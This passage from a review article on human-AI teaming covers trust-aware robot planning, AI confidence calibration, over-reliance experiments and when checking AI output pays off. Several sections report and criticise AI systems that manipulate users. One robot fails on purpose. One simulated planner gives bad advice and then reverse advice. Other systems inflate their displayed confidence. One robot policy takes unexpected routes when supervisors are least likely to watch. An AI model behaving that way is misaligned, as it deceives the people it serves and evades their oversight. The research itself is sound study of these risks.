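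Chen and colleagues planned the robot's moves with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is a method for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. The objects on the table are visible, but the person's trust is not, so the planner keeps a running estimate of it on a scale from 1 to 7. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the present actions. The estimate of trust therefore has to stand in for the whole history of the interaction. At each step, the planner works through four things:

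1. It estimates trust from what the person has done so far and from the robot's successes and failures.
2. For each object the robot could take next, it predicts how likely the person is to step in at that level of trust.
3. It predicts how each outcome would change her trust, and so her behaviour towards the remaining objects.
4. It picks the object with the highest expected total of points now and later.

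The researchers based these predictions on trust ratings and choices they collected from 222 people online. When people let the robot continue, their trust rose if it succeeded and fell if it failed. Trust stayed level or fell slightly when they stepped in.

The resulting plan moves the bottles first and leaves the glass until last. A comparison planner that ignored changes in trust started with the glass because the glass was worth the most. With the trust-aware plan, the 201 people in an online experiment stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In a laboratory experiment with a real robot and 20 people, they stepped in 100% less often for the can and 71% less often for the glass. The team's total reward was also significantly higher with the trust-aware plan, both online (F(1,199) = 7.81, p = 0.006) and in the laboratory (F(1,18) = 11.22, p = 0.004).

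Average trust developed similarly in both conditions. The trust-aware plan helped because people had seen the robot succeed before it reached for the objects they worried about. This is good evidence for measuring results directly, since a designer who looked only at average trust would have seen no reason to prefer the trust-aware plan.

Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, studied a robot that earns trust before using it. In their study, 79 people, mostly students, supervised a robot whose map differed from theirs, so its most efficient route could look like a mistake. In each of ten rounds, a supervisor could watch the robot and stop it, or label images for extra points. Under the trust-aware policy, the robot took the route people expected while trust was low and the efficient route once trust was high.

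Total effort, which combines the robot's work with the supervisor's time, averaged 156 under this policy and 3,170 when the robot always took the expected route. Most of that gap must come from one of the four maps, where the researchers had set the effort at 500 for the expected route and 19 for the efficient one. The reported t value of 9.63 also doesn't fit the reported standard deviations, which imply a value of about 3 or 4. The policy probably did save effort, but the size of the saving is weak evidence of how much it would save on other tasks.

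### When seeking trust lowers performance

If a robot is unreliable, the best plan may be to lower people's trust in it. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that drops a glass 90% of the time and can also fail on purpose. The robot first reaches for a can, to test how much the person trusts it. If she lets it continue, it deliberately drops some bottles so that she will step in when it reaches for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximized trust. The difference is statistically clear but small, and the researchers did not test deliberate failure on people. They chose deliberate failure partly because their robot arm could not speak, whereas a robot that could speak would only have to warn her about the glass.

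*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) shows how a planner can come to manipulate its partner. The researchers simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites in a town for threats. The robot scans each site and recommends whether the person should wear protective gear, which keeps her safe but slows her down. The score subtracts points for injuries and lost time, so a score closer to zero is better.

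A person who distrusts the robot ignores its recommendation and uses her own judgement in the "disuse" model, but does the opposite of what it recommends in the "reverse psychology" model. If she reliably does the opposite, low trust is about as useful to the planner as high trust, because the robot can get her to wear protective gear by advising her to leave it off. Middling trust is the least useful because her response is close to random. In this simulation, a failure also affects trust twice as much as a success, so trust leaves the middle range fastest by falling. The planner therefore has the robot give bad advice until she distrusts it, and then has it recommend the opposite of what she should do.

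The robot manipulates her because doing so maximizes the mission score under that model of the person, not because anyone programmed it to. With the disuse model, the planner doesn't manipulate her, because a person who stops listening to it relies on poorer information.

To correct the behaviour, Guo, Shi and Yang added a bonus for gaining trust. The bonus is largest early in the mission. The table gives average scores for a robot with accurate sensors and a person whose trust starts low, at 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

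| Planner expects a distrustful person to | She actually | Mission score only | With trust bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| do the opposite | does the opposite | −768 | −833 |
| do the opposite | uses her own judgement | −809 | −763 |
| use her own judgement | does the opposite | −878 | −877 |
| use her own judgement | uses her own judgement | −711 | −713 |

Seeking trust lowers performance in the first row, where the planner correctly predicts that she will do the opposite and the bonus stops it from exploiting this. If her trust starts at 0.67 instead, the results are −798 and −801, so the bonus barely lowers performance, as in the last row. Seeking trust therefore noticeably lowers performance only in the narrow case where a person starts out distrustful and reacts in a way the planner can exploit and correctly predicts.

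In the second row, the planner wrongly expects opposites. Without the bonus, it scores about 100 points worse than a planner with the right model. The bonus recovers almost half of that loss because honest behaviour limits the harm from misjudging people.

These are simulations, and the evidence that Guo, Shi and Yang cite for reverse psychology comes from interactions between people, so the effect sizes may not carry over to real teams. The mechanism is more general, because a planner that optimises only for results will exploit any regularity in human behaviour that improves them, whether or not people would agree to it.

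### Misleading the user

Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that the AI in their experiments can mislead people. The practice can be defended on the grounds that participants wanted to answer correctly, and altering the AI's reported confidence helped them do so. This defence is stronger when the decision affects someone else, because a patient has more at stake in a correct diagnosis than the doctor has in seeing an accurate confidence percentage.

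However, people use a confidence figure for more than the decision the designer planned for. Suppose a doctor orders a second test whenever an AI is less than 75% sure. If the display shows 80% when the true figure is 60%, she may accept a diagnosis that is more likely to be right than her own, but skip a test her patient needs. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that a designer could choose the parameters to give serious mistakes more weight. That only helps with decisions the designer has foreseen, while a true figure is useful for other decisions too.

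The designer's aims may also differ from the user's. Li and colleagues accept that people may adjust confidence with good intentions, but warn that someone with a vested interest could use the same technique to steer users into choices that harm them. They call for an industry standard on whether developers may adjust confidence at all.

One useful test is whether a method would still work if the user knew about it. Moving the bottles first would probably pass, because each success is real evidence of what the robot can do, and knowing the reason for the order would give the user no cause to trust it less. Dropping bottles on purpose would fail, because a user who knew the drops were deliberate would learn nothing from them about the robot's grip.

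Exaggerated confidence also seems to fail. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, only 26% of people with the overconfident AI noticed its overconfidence. In a second experiment, the researchers told 126 participants how the AI's confidence compared with its accuracy and gave them feedback on ten practice questions. Now 74% recognized the overconfidence. They accepted wrong advice less often than people in the first experiment but rejected right advice more often. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly different from the earlier 7.2. They also trusted the AI's predictions less, with an average rating of 4.4 instead of 5.2, although the predictions were just as accurate.

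The robot studied by Zahedi and colleagues is a harder case. Its efficient routes reached the goal, so supervisors were right to trust it. But the policy works partly because supervisors who trust the robot watch it less. The researchers estimated that people monitored it about 72% of the time at the lowest level of trust and 23% at the highest. In a simulated Mars mission, the planner used the unexpected route only at the highest level of trust, where the supervisor was least likely to see it and lose trust. Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot's model of the task is correct. They acknowledge that if the model might be wrong, the planner should allow for failures that nobody is watching for, so that it doesn't build more trust than the robot deserves.

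A designer can sometimes adapt the display to its users without misreporting anything. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 703 people played an online card game with an AI's help. The researchers adjusted the AI's confidence so that it was accurate separately for players who were more and less sure of their own predictions, a property called multicalibration. If the display shows 70%, the AI should be right about 70% of the time both when the player is confident and when she is not. This adjustment improved the players' results. It responds to a problem raised in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), that ordinary calibration may not help a team because people can have information the AI lacks.

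A robot's designer can decide in advance how much performance to give up for honest behaviour. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) presents a method that adds a reward for gaining trust and guarantees that the loss of task reward stays below a chosen limit. In a simulation of the protective-gear problem with a moderate limit, the robot gave trustworthy advice in more situations than without the extra reward.

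### Users who differ and users who learn

Any method of this kind depends on an accurate model of the user. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted one curve to the average participant, and the British results suggest that it holds for similar people on similar tasks. They did not test experts, who may have better reasons to resist advice. Using the same curve with someone who already defers too much to the AI would make that person defer even more. The researchers argue that practical use would require a model of behaviour that allows for its own errors, which they left to future research.

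The researchers also assumed that participants' behaviour stayed the same throughout the 32 questions, which they answered without finding out which answers were right. An everyday user of a diagnostic tool will eventually notice that predictions marked 80% are right only 60% of the time, and may start to adjust for the exaggeration. The designer could respond by exaggerating more, but the second experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that people would then also stop believing the AI's correct predictions.

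The exaggeration may affect even users who never notice it. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. Most participants were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so the shift worsened their calibration. Poorer calibration was associated with less accurate decisions. An AI that overstates its confidence could strengthen this effect.

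*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) suggests that understatement can have the opposite effect. In the experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They practised with correct answers, then with an AI that was about 94% accurate, and finally worked alone. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. A second group saw corrected probabilities, which were above 90% or below 10% for most images, and a third saw only the AI's verdict.

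Only the group with the cautious figures became better calibrated. Their calibration error fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, where 0 is perfect, while the other groups' stayed the same. Their accuracy improved by about four percentage points, but the difference from the other groups' improvement was within the margin of error. They seem to have learned to be less sure in general, without learning which cells were difficult. The researchers tested them in the same session, so the effect may not last.

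This supports the idea that the most accurate display is not always the most useful, but it also complicates the case for exaggeration. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* notes that the figures that work best for today's joint decisions may be the opposite of those that work best for learning. A designer who maximizes team accuracy this week could leave people less able to judge their own answers, and so less able to contribute when the AI is wrong. The paper rejects covert misreporting and proposes that systems keep the AI's calibrated probability available to users and label any version altered for teaching.

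## Does better-calibrated reliance make teams more accurate?

A design that makes people more careful with an AI's advice can reduce both over-reliance and useful reliance. Its effect on the team's accuracy depends on how much each falls and on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the person.

### How large a fall in over-reliance is enough

Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. In a task with two options, the person is right in the remaining share, 1 − *q*. Suppose a new design lowers both over-reliance and useful reliance. For every disagreement, the team gains (1 − *q*) times the fall in over-reliance and loses *q* times the fall in useful reliance. It becomes more accurate only if:

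$$\frac{\text{fall in over-reliance}}{\text{fall in useful reliance}} > \frac{q}{1-q}$$

In the example of 100 decisions, this bar was 2 and design B's ratio exactly matched it, which is why the two designs tied.

The threshold rises quickly as the AI improves. The table is for a hypothetical person who gets 70 of 100 questions right alone and an AI whose mistakes are unrelated to hers.

| AI accuracy | Only the AI right | Only the person right | q | Bar, q/(1 − q) |
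|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21 | 21 | 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 24 | 14 | 63% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 27 | 7 | 79% | 3.9 |
| 95% | 28.5 | 3.5 | 89% | 8.1 |
| 99% | 29.7 | 0.7 | 98% | 42 |

If a design lowers over-reliance by 40 points and useful reliance by 20, it adds 0.8 right answers per 100 with the 80%-accurate AI but removes 2.6 with the 90%-accurate one. A warning that helped users of an early system could therefore harm users of a more accurate successor, even if they react to it in the same way. If the AI is less accurate than the person, a cautious design can make the team more accurate even when it lowers useful reliance somewhat more than over-reliance.

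The bar also rises when the AI and the person make the same mistakes. Suppose the AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the person answers 70. If their mistakes are unrelated, only the AI is right on 24 questions and only the person is right on 14. If they tend to fail on the same questions, those numbers might be 15 and 5. The difference is always 10, but the bar is the ratio of the two numbers, which rises from 1.7 to 3.

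The condition counts all errors equally. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold is a third as high. The condition matters only when useful reliance falls. A design that helps people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones can lower over-reliance without lowering useful reliance, and then any drop in over-reliance makes the team more accurate.

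Calibrated confidence is supposed to work by sorting disagreements into groups with different values of *q*. People can then follow the AI when its confidence is high and use their own judgement when it is low. But keeping their own answers in the low-confidence group helps only if *q* is below one half there, meaning they are more accurate than the AI on those questions.

### Three experiments

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this idea on 72 people recruited online. Participants predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight details such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice questions, they answered 40 more, first alone and then with an AI's help. They earned five cents for each right final answer and lost two for each wrong one. The researchers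 chose questions that spread the AI's confidence evenly between 50% and 100%. Half the participants saw this confidence, stated as how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

When the AI's confidence was above 80%, participants who could see it switched to the AI's answer more often than those who could not, but at lower levels there was little difference. Participants who could not see the confidence switched about equally often at every level. The researchers describe this as better trust calibration, although they measured behaviour, not attitudes. The change in behaviour was clear (p < 0.001), but the accuracy of final answers did not differ significantly.

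Half the participants could not see the AI's prediction when deciding whether to hand it a question, and the confidence score affected them in the same way. In a follow-up, instead of a confidence score, nine people saw a chart of how much each detail had influenced the AI's prediction. Their reliance did not track the AI's confidence, and they were no more accurate.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely think through each suggestion and instead form a general rule about whether to follow the AI. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI, programmed to identify the right ingredient in 75% of meals, suggested replacements.

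In the simple designs, people immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation, and in some cases also saw how confident the AI was when it was unsure. The other designs added one of three cognitive forcing functions, which made people answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. In this table, over-reliance is the share of all the questions the AI got wrong on which people followed its suggestion.

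| | No AI | Simple designs | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Over-reliance on the ingredient to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole answer right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Over-reliance on the whole answer | – | 30% | 26% |

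Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on the choice of ingredient from 64% to 48% (p = 0.003). Over-reliance on the whole answer fell from 30% to 26%, but this change was not significant. Across all questions, people were about equally accurate with and without cognitive forcing.

People using the simple designs got 56% of ingredients right overall but only 8% when the AI was wrong, so they must have got about 72% right when it was correct. The same calculation gives about 67% for people using cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong but lowered it by about 5 points on the three-quarters it got right, leaving only a small overall gain. The AI alone would have found the right ingredient in 75% of meals, so both groups would have done better on this measure by always following it.

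People who said they would like to use a system often, or who trusted its suggestions more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Those who found the task harder tended to spot the right ingredient better in such cases. These are correlations, and average liking did not differ significantly between the simple and forcing designs, but they suggest that a company choosing a design by user ratings could easily pick one that leaves people worse at catching the AI's errors.

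The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant.

Bo and colleagues tested three interventions on advice from GPT-4o, using law-school questions and photographs of jars of beans. One group saw a reminder to verify the advice, another saw highlights on words the model had assigned a low probability, and a third saw the model's reasoning without its final answer. The table shows both kinds of reliance. In the bean task, "any move" means a weight of advice above 0.01, and "full adoption" means a weight above 0.99.

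| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Answer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law questions: useful reliance | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Law questions: over-reliance | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Beans, any move: useful reliance | 91% | 91% | 93% | 67% |
| Beans, any move: over-reliance | 85% | 78% | 77% | 57% |
| Beans, full adoption: useful reliance | 47% | 39% | 30% | 34% |
| Beans, full adoption: over-reliance | 32% | 21% | 23% | 33% |

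None of the interventions changed accuracy significantly on either task. Each reduced over-reliance on at least one task, but most also tended to reduce useful reliance. The clearest losses were in the bean task, where useful reliance fell from 91% to 67% when people had to work out the AI's answer themselves (p < 0.001), and highlighting reduced full adoption of good advice from 47% to 30% (p = 0.02). On the law questions, the falls in useful reliance were not significant. The disclaimer did best there, reducing over-reliance without reducing useful reliance.

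Whether these interventions improve accuracy depends on how often the advice is right. Bo and colleagues randomly gave each person right or wrong advice on a law question, so its correctness was unrelated to their first answer. People got 36% right alone. If the advice is right half the time, an intervention must therefore reduce over-reliance by more than about 1.8 points for each point of useful reliance lost to improve accuracy. Highlighting reduced over-reliance by 18 points and useful reliance by 14, so it would lower accuracy. Withholding the answer would raise accuracy, since it reduced over-reliance by 19 points and useful reliance by only 8.

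These figures are approximate because Bo and colleagues also count switches from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance. If the advice had been right 90% of the time, the bar would have been 16, and withholding the answer would have led to about four fewer right answers per 100, assuming the same changes in behaviour. Experiments that make an AI wrong half the time are useful for observing over-reliance, but they make designs that increase scepticism look more effective than they would be with a more accurate AI.

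### What the experiments could have missed

A non-significant result may mean that a design has no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Statistical power is the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

Bo and colleagues chose their sample size to detect changes in the ratio between following right advice and following wrong advice. Each person answered only two questions of each kind, so each version of the advice received about 200 answers per task. That gives an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy difference of about 14 percentage points, which is far more than a disclaimer is likely to achieve. The disclaimer's improvement on the reliance ratio is also uncertain, because it was the only significant result in 12 comparisons (p = 0.04) and chance alone could easily produce one.

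Zhang and colleagues mainly compared 36 people who saw the AI's confidence with 36 who did not, and had only nine people in each of eight combinations of conditions. With 40 answers per person, the smallest gain in accuracy they could reliably detect was, at best, four or five points. The standard errors that Buçinca and colleagues report are compatible with a difference of about five points in either direction. None of the three experiments therefore rules out a modest gain. The best evidence that over-reliance can fall without a noticeable gain in accuracy comes from the cognitive forcing experiment. People did better there when the AI was wrong, but an apparent loss when it was right offset most of that improvement.

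The experiments from 2020 and 2021 are also dated, because nobody now uses the AI they tested. One used a small model trained on old census data, and the other used a simulation with planned errors. GPT-4o is closer to current tools, but participants saw fixed answers and couldn't ask it questions. The effects may differ in size with current AI, and users would find it harder to improve on a much more accurate system.

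Other experiments did find gains. In the photograph-matching experiment by Li and colleagues, calibrated AI confidence improved people's accuracy more than exaggerated or understated confidence did. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) focused on the person's confidence instead of the AI's. They argue that overconfident people dismiss correct advice and underconfident people accept wrong advice, even when the AI's confidence is accurate.

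Ma and colleagues first tested three exercises on people working without AI. Thinking of reasons they might be wrong brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, as did getting feedback on their calibration. Treating each answer as a bet did not clearly help. When the researchers then added an AI, calibrating people's confidence reduced under-reliance and improved performance, but did not reduce over-reliance. A team can improve without reducing over-reliance because accepting more right advice, and no more wrong advice, makes it more accurate.

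### Why calibrated confidence may not help

Zhang and colleagues think showing people the AI's confidence scores failed to improve accuracy because people and the AI found the same questions hard. People got 65% right alone and the AI 75%, and people were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence. When the AI was confident, people usually agreed with it already, so following it more often changed few answers. When it was unsure, their own answers were no better. Using only the confidence score, people would have done best by following the AI every time.

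Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to derive a general limit from this explanation. They argue that if a person's and an AI's errors are too closely correlated, no rule for combining their answers and stated confidence can beat the better of the two. This is consistent with how shared mistakes limit a team's accuracy, but the correlation threshold they propose is a poor practical guide. Its simple form applies only when the person and the AI are both barely better than guessing. They also claim that more accurate partners need less closely correlated errors, but their formula implies the opposite.

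Calibrated confidence can also fail when the person knows something the AI does not. Suppose a patient is as likely as not to have a disease before any tests. On its own, a shadow on a scan would make the disease three times as likely to be present as absent, but the patient's history, on its own, would make it five times as likely to be absent as present. The AI sees only the scan and displays a 75% chance of disease. This is calibrated, because three in four patients with such scans have the disease.

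The doctor sees both the scan and the history, so the correct odds are 3 to 5, or 37.5%. If she treats the AI's 75% as new evidence, she multiplies her odds by three and gets 9 to 5, or 64%. She has counted the shadow twice and reached the wrong conclusion, even though the AI's confidence was accurate and she believed it. She can't tell from the figure alone how much of what she already knows went into it.

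*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* attributes this explanation for the disappointing results of confidence scores to Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez. They argue that an AI that assists people should also be calibrated with respect to the user's own confidence, a property known as human-aligned calibration. In the example, the system would look at past patients for whom the scan suggested 75% and the doctor was about 37% sure, find that about 37% of them had the disease, and display that figure.

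This is the multicalibration that improved results in the card game with 703 players. It requires the system to ask people how sure they are before it advises them, and to have enough past cases at each combination of their confidence and its own. The figure also depends on who is using the system, so a new doctor, or one who has become better at reading scans, may need a different adjustment.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* examines whether a formula, rather than the person, could combine the two judgments. One approach calculates a joint prediction from the AI's probabilities and the person's answer. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, this prediction stays calibrated with respect to the AI's information but not the person's, because the formula receives only the person's final choice, such as "no disease", and not how strongly each piece of evidence supported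 it.

Another approach uses a program to send each case to either the person or the AI. This automates the choice, but it still requires information about who is better on which cases. If a doctor's advantage comes from a conversation with the patient that no computer recorded, the program can't identify the patients for whom that conversation matters. These results don't show that combining people and AI is useless.

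### Results across 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed the differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring systems.

| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
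|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Same, people better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| Same, AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually improved people's work, but on average the team did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether this counts as failure depends on the alternative. If law or safety requires a person to decide, the team should be compared with people working alone. An organization that could let the AI decide by itself should compare the team with whichever of the two does better alone.

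The contrast in the last two rows fits the condition for a gain. The better the AI is compared with the person, the less often she is right when they disagree, and the more accuracy she loses by overriding it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the contrast also arises because people who are better at a task are better at judging when to trust advice about it.

They cite an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI got 73% right, people alone 55% and the team 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI again got 73% right, but people alone got 81% and the team 90%. If the errors were unrelated, the bar was about 2.2 for the hotel reviews and 0.6 for the birds.

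Vaccaro and colleagues found that whether an experiment displayed the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to how the team performed relative to the better of the human or the AI working alone. This is only indirect evidence about calibrated reliance, because they compared experiments with different tasks and participants and did not examine whether each display changed how well people's reliance matched the AI's correctness. The results also varied widely, and much of that variation remains unexplained.

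The difference between decision and creation tasks was significant (p = 0.006), but the gain on creation tasks alone was not, partly because there were only 34 results for them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work, people can supply the idea while the AI fills in routine detail, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each make the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain was not significant. Most of the research in the sample predates the widespread use of chatbots, so it is weak evidence about current creative tools.

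### A simulated user with better calibration

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model the double-counting problem mathematically in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. Correlation neglect means treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. In their model, the person and the AI each have a set of clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap multiplies the AI's evidence by a weight that represents her trust, then adds the result to her own evidence.

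Suppose a person gets 76% right alone and gives the AI's evidence full weight. If half of the AI's clues overlap with the person's, the formulas imply that the team is more accurate than either member alone as long as the AI is less than about 82% accurate. If 90% of the clues overlap, the AI must be between about 74% and 77% accurate for the team to beat both. With a weaker AI, the team is less accurate than the person alone, and with a stronger one, it is less accurate than the AI alone.

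In this model, trusting the AI less can protect people. If a person gives the AI's evidence full weight, a weak AI can start to do harm once more than half of its clues overlap. If they give it half the weight, the overlap must exceed three-quarters. But a cautious person also gains less from a strong AI. The level of trust that makes the team most accurate therefore depends on what the AI knows and what the person already knows, and it isn't always the level that gives the AI's evidence full weight.

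Kong and colleagues then applied the model to existing data from the ChatBench experiment, in which people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They used 2,199 answers from 315 people who had answered alone before seeing the AI's response. Overall accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI. The estimated overlap was small, at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so this was a weak test of the theory of double counting. The larger problem was that people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

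To see what better calibration could achieve, the researchers simulated replacing people's choices with a rule when they disagreed with the AI. The rule picked the answer more likely to be right, given how confident the person was and how often the AI got that question right.

| | People with AI | Simulated rule | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.7% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | about 78.1% | 78.7% |

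With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements, while real people did so in 70%. Most of the rule's improvement probably came from following a better adviser more often. The rule still scored slightly below the AI alone. It also used the AI's accuracy on each question, which no user would know and which the researchers measured by running the AI up to 50 times and checking its answers.

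With Llama, real people did better than the rule even though they lacked that information. Kong and colleagues suggest that people could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers. This is modest evidence that people can contribute something a confidence score doesn't capture. The 2.6-point gain with GPT-4o is therefore not a general estimate of the benefit of calibrated trust. No one has shown that an interface could get real people to behave like the rule.

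### What would settle the question

A better test would use a current AI, leave its errors as they naturally occur, and make accuracy the main outcome. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 82%, an experiment needs about 6,300 answers in each group, and more if some people are consistently better than others. A few hundred people per group, each answering 40 questions, would probably be enough. The researchers should report how often the person and the AI were both right, only the AI was right, only the person was right, and both were wrong. Readers could then calculate the bar and judge whether the result would hold for a better AI.

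The experiment would also need a comparison group that follows the AI just as often but doesn't see calibrated confidence. Researchers could create this group by, for example, encouraging people to rely on the AI more or less. If people who saw calibrated confidence did better than this group, they must have learned which advice to follow. If the groups did equally well, any gain over ordinary advice would come from how often people followed the AI, and an employer could get it more easily through encouragement alone.

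Finally, researchers should vary whether people know something the AI doesn't. Zhang and colleagues tried this by hiding marital status from the AI in half of their conditions, but the model's accuracy on test data fell only from 84% to 83%, so people had little to add. A stronger test would randomly give some participants information that the AI lacks and that often changes the right answer, then compare ordinary calibrated confidence with human-aligned confidence. If neither raised accuracy even for these participants, there would be little reason to expect better-calibrated reliance to make teams more accurate elsewhere.

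## When is checking the AI worth the time?

Checking an AI's answer takes time, and most checks of a good AI find nothing wrong. Someone who skips the check and accepts a wrong answer has over-relied, but she may still have made a sensible choice. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would catch and correct the mistake, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* the cost of checking. A check is worth making only if:

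$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose an AI drafts replies to a firm's customers and 5% of the drafts contain a mistake. An employee who reads a draft catches 60% of mistakes, and each mistake that gets through costs the firm $20. Reading a draft takes two minutes, or about $1 of her time. The average check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $20 = $0.60, which is less than it costs, so she should send the drafts unread. A researcher would record that she accepted 100% of the AI's mistakes, even though she was doing what was best for her employer. If a mistake cost $100, the average check would save $3 and she should read every draft.

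Checking becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves, as in Dell'Acqua's model of a recruiter. With a 5% error rate, checking is worthwhile once a mistake costs more than about $33. With a 1% error rate, the threshold is $167. Checking can also do harm when people replace right answers with wrong ones, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters sometimes did even with a perfect AI. *c* includes that harm.

It helps to know which answers are risky. Suppose 80 of every 100 drafts are routine and have a 1% error rate, while the other 20 are unusual and have a 21% error rate. The average is still 5%. Reading an unusual draft saves $2.52 on average and reading a routine one saves $0.12, so the employee should read only the unusual ones. She then catches about 2.5 of the 5 mistakes. Reading everything would catch 3 but take five times as long. Calibrated confidence could be useful even if it never makes a team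 more accurate, because people could use it to decide which checks to skip.

### Mazes, explanations and rewards

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people respond to the effort and benefits of checking an AI. Across five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. In the main experiments, a simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Participants could solve the maze themselves, check the suggestion, or accept it unchecked. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted.

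Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake. The first experiment varied the difficulty by using mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. People who saw only the AI's suggestion over-relied on it more on the medium mazes than on the small ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference on small or medium mazes, but on the large ones, which took the most effort to solve alone, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. The researchers had expected a benefit on medium mazes too, and suggest that these were not hard enough for the highlighting to save much work.

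The second experiment made the explanation harder to use by giving some people the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to follow across the maze. They over-relied more than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as people who got no explanation. In a third experiment, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall. Average over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.

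Next, the researchers paid 114 people one cent for each right answer on half of the large mazes and 50 cents on the other half. People over-relied less when the reward was higher. However, raising the reward had less than half the estimated effect of highlighting the path, which made mistakes easier to see (0.93 against 2.47 in the researchers' statistical models).

The last experiment measured how much people would pay for explanations. The 76 participants chose between solving mazes with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving them with an explanation for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for highlighting on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions. These sums are very small, since 100 credits were worth ten cents at most, but people valued an explanation more when it saved them more work.

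The reward experiment is the best evidence that over-reliance is partly a choice. The mazes were no easier when the reward was 50 cents, so the higher reward must have changed how people approached them. Greater over-reliance on harder mazes is weaker evidence, because people may have tried to check and failed. None of the experiments shows that people check the right amount. In the first three, the researchers paid participants $4 however many mazes they solved, which gave them little financial reason to check. High over-reliance under those conditions may be a poor guide to how people behave when their mistakes have consequences.

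Vasconcelos and colleagues use the same reasoning to account for earlier experiments in which explanations failed to reduce over-reliance. An explanation doesn't make checking easier if reading it takes as much effort as doing the task. They suggest that cognitive forcing functions instead work by making it harder to accept an answer unchecked. Their own explanations were unusually helpful because they exposed every mistake. Many real explanations only list what influenced a prediction, which may not reveal whether it is wrong.

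In some research, clinicians said they had no time to study explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. One careful validation can serve thousands of patients, but it can't show which patients will get a wrong prediction.

### Working against the clock

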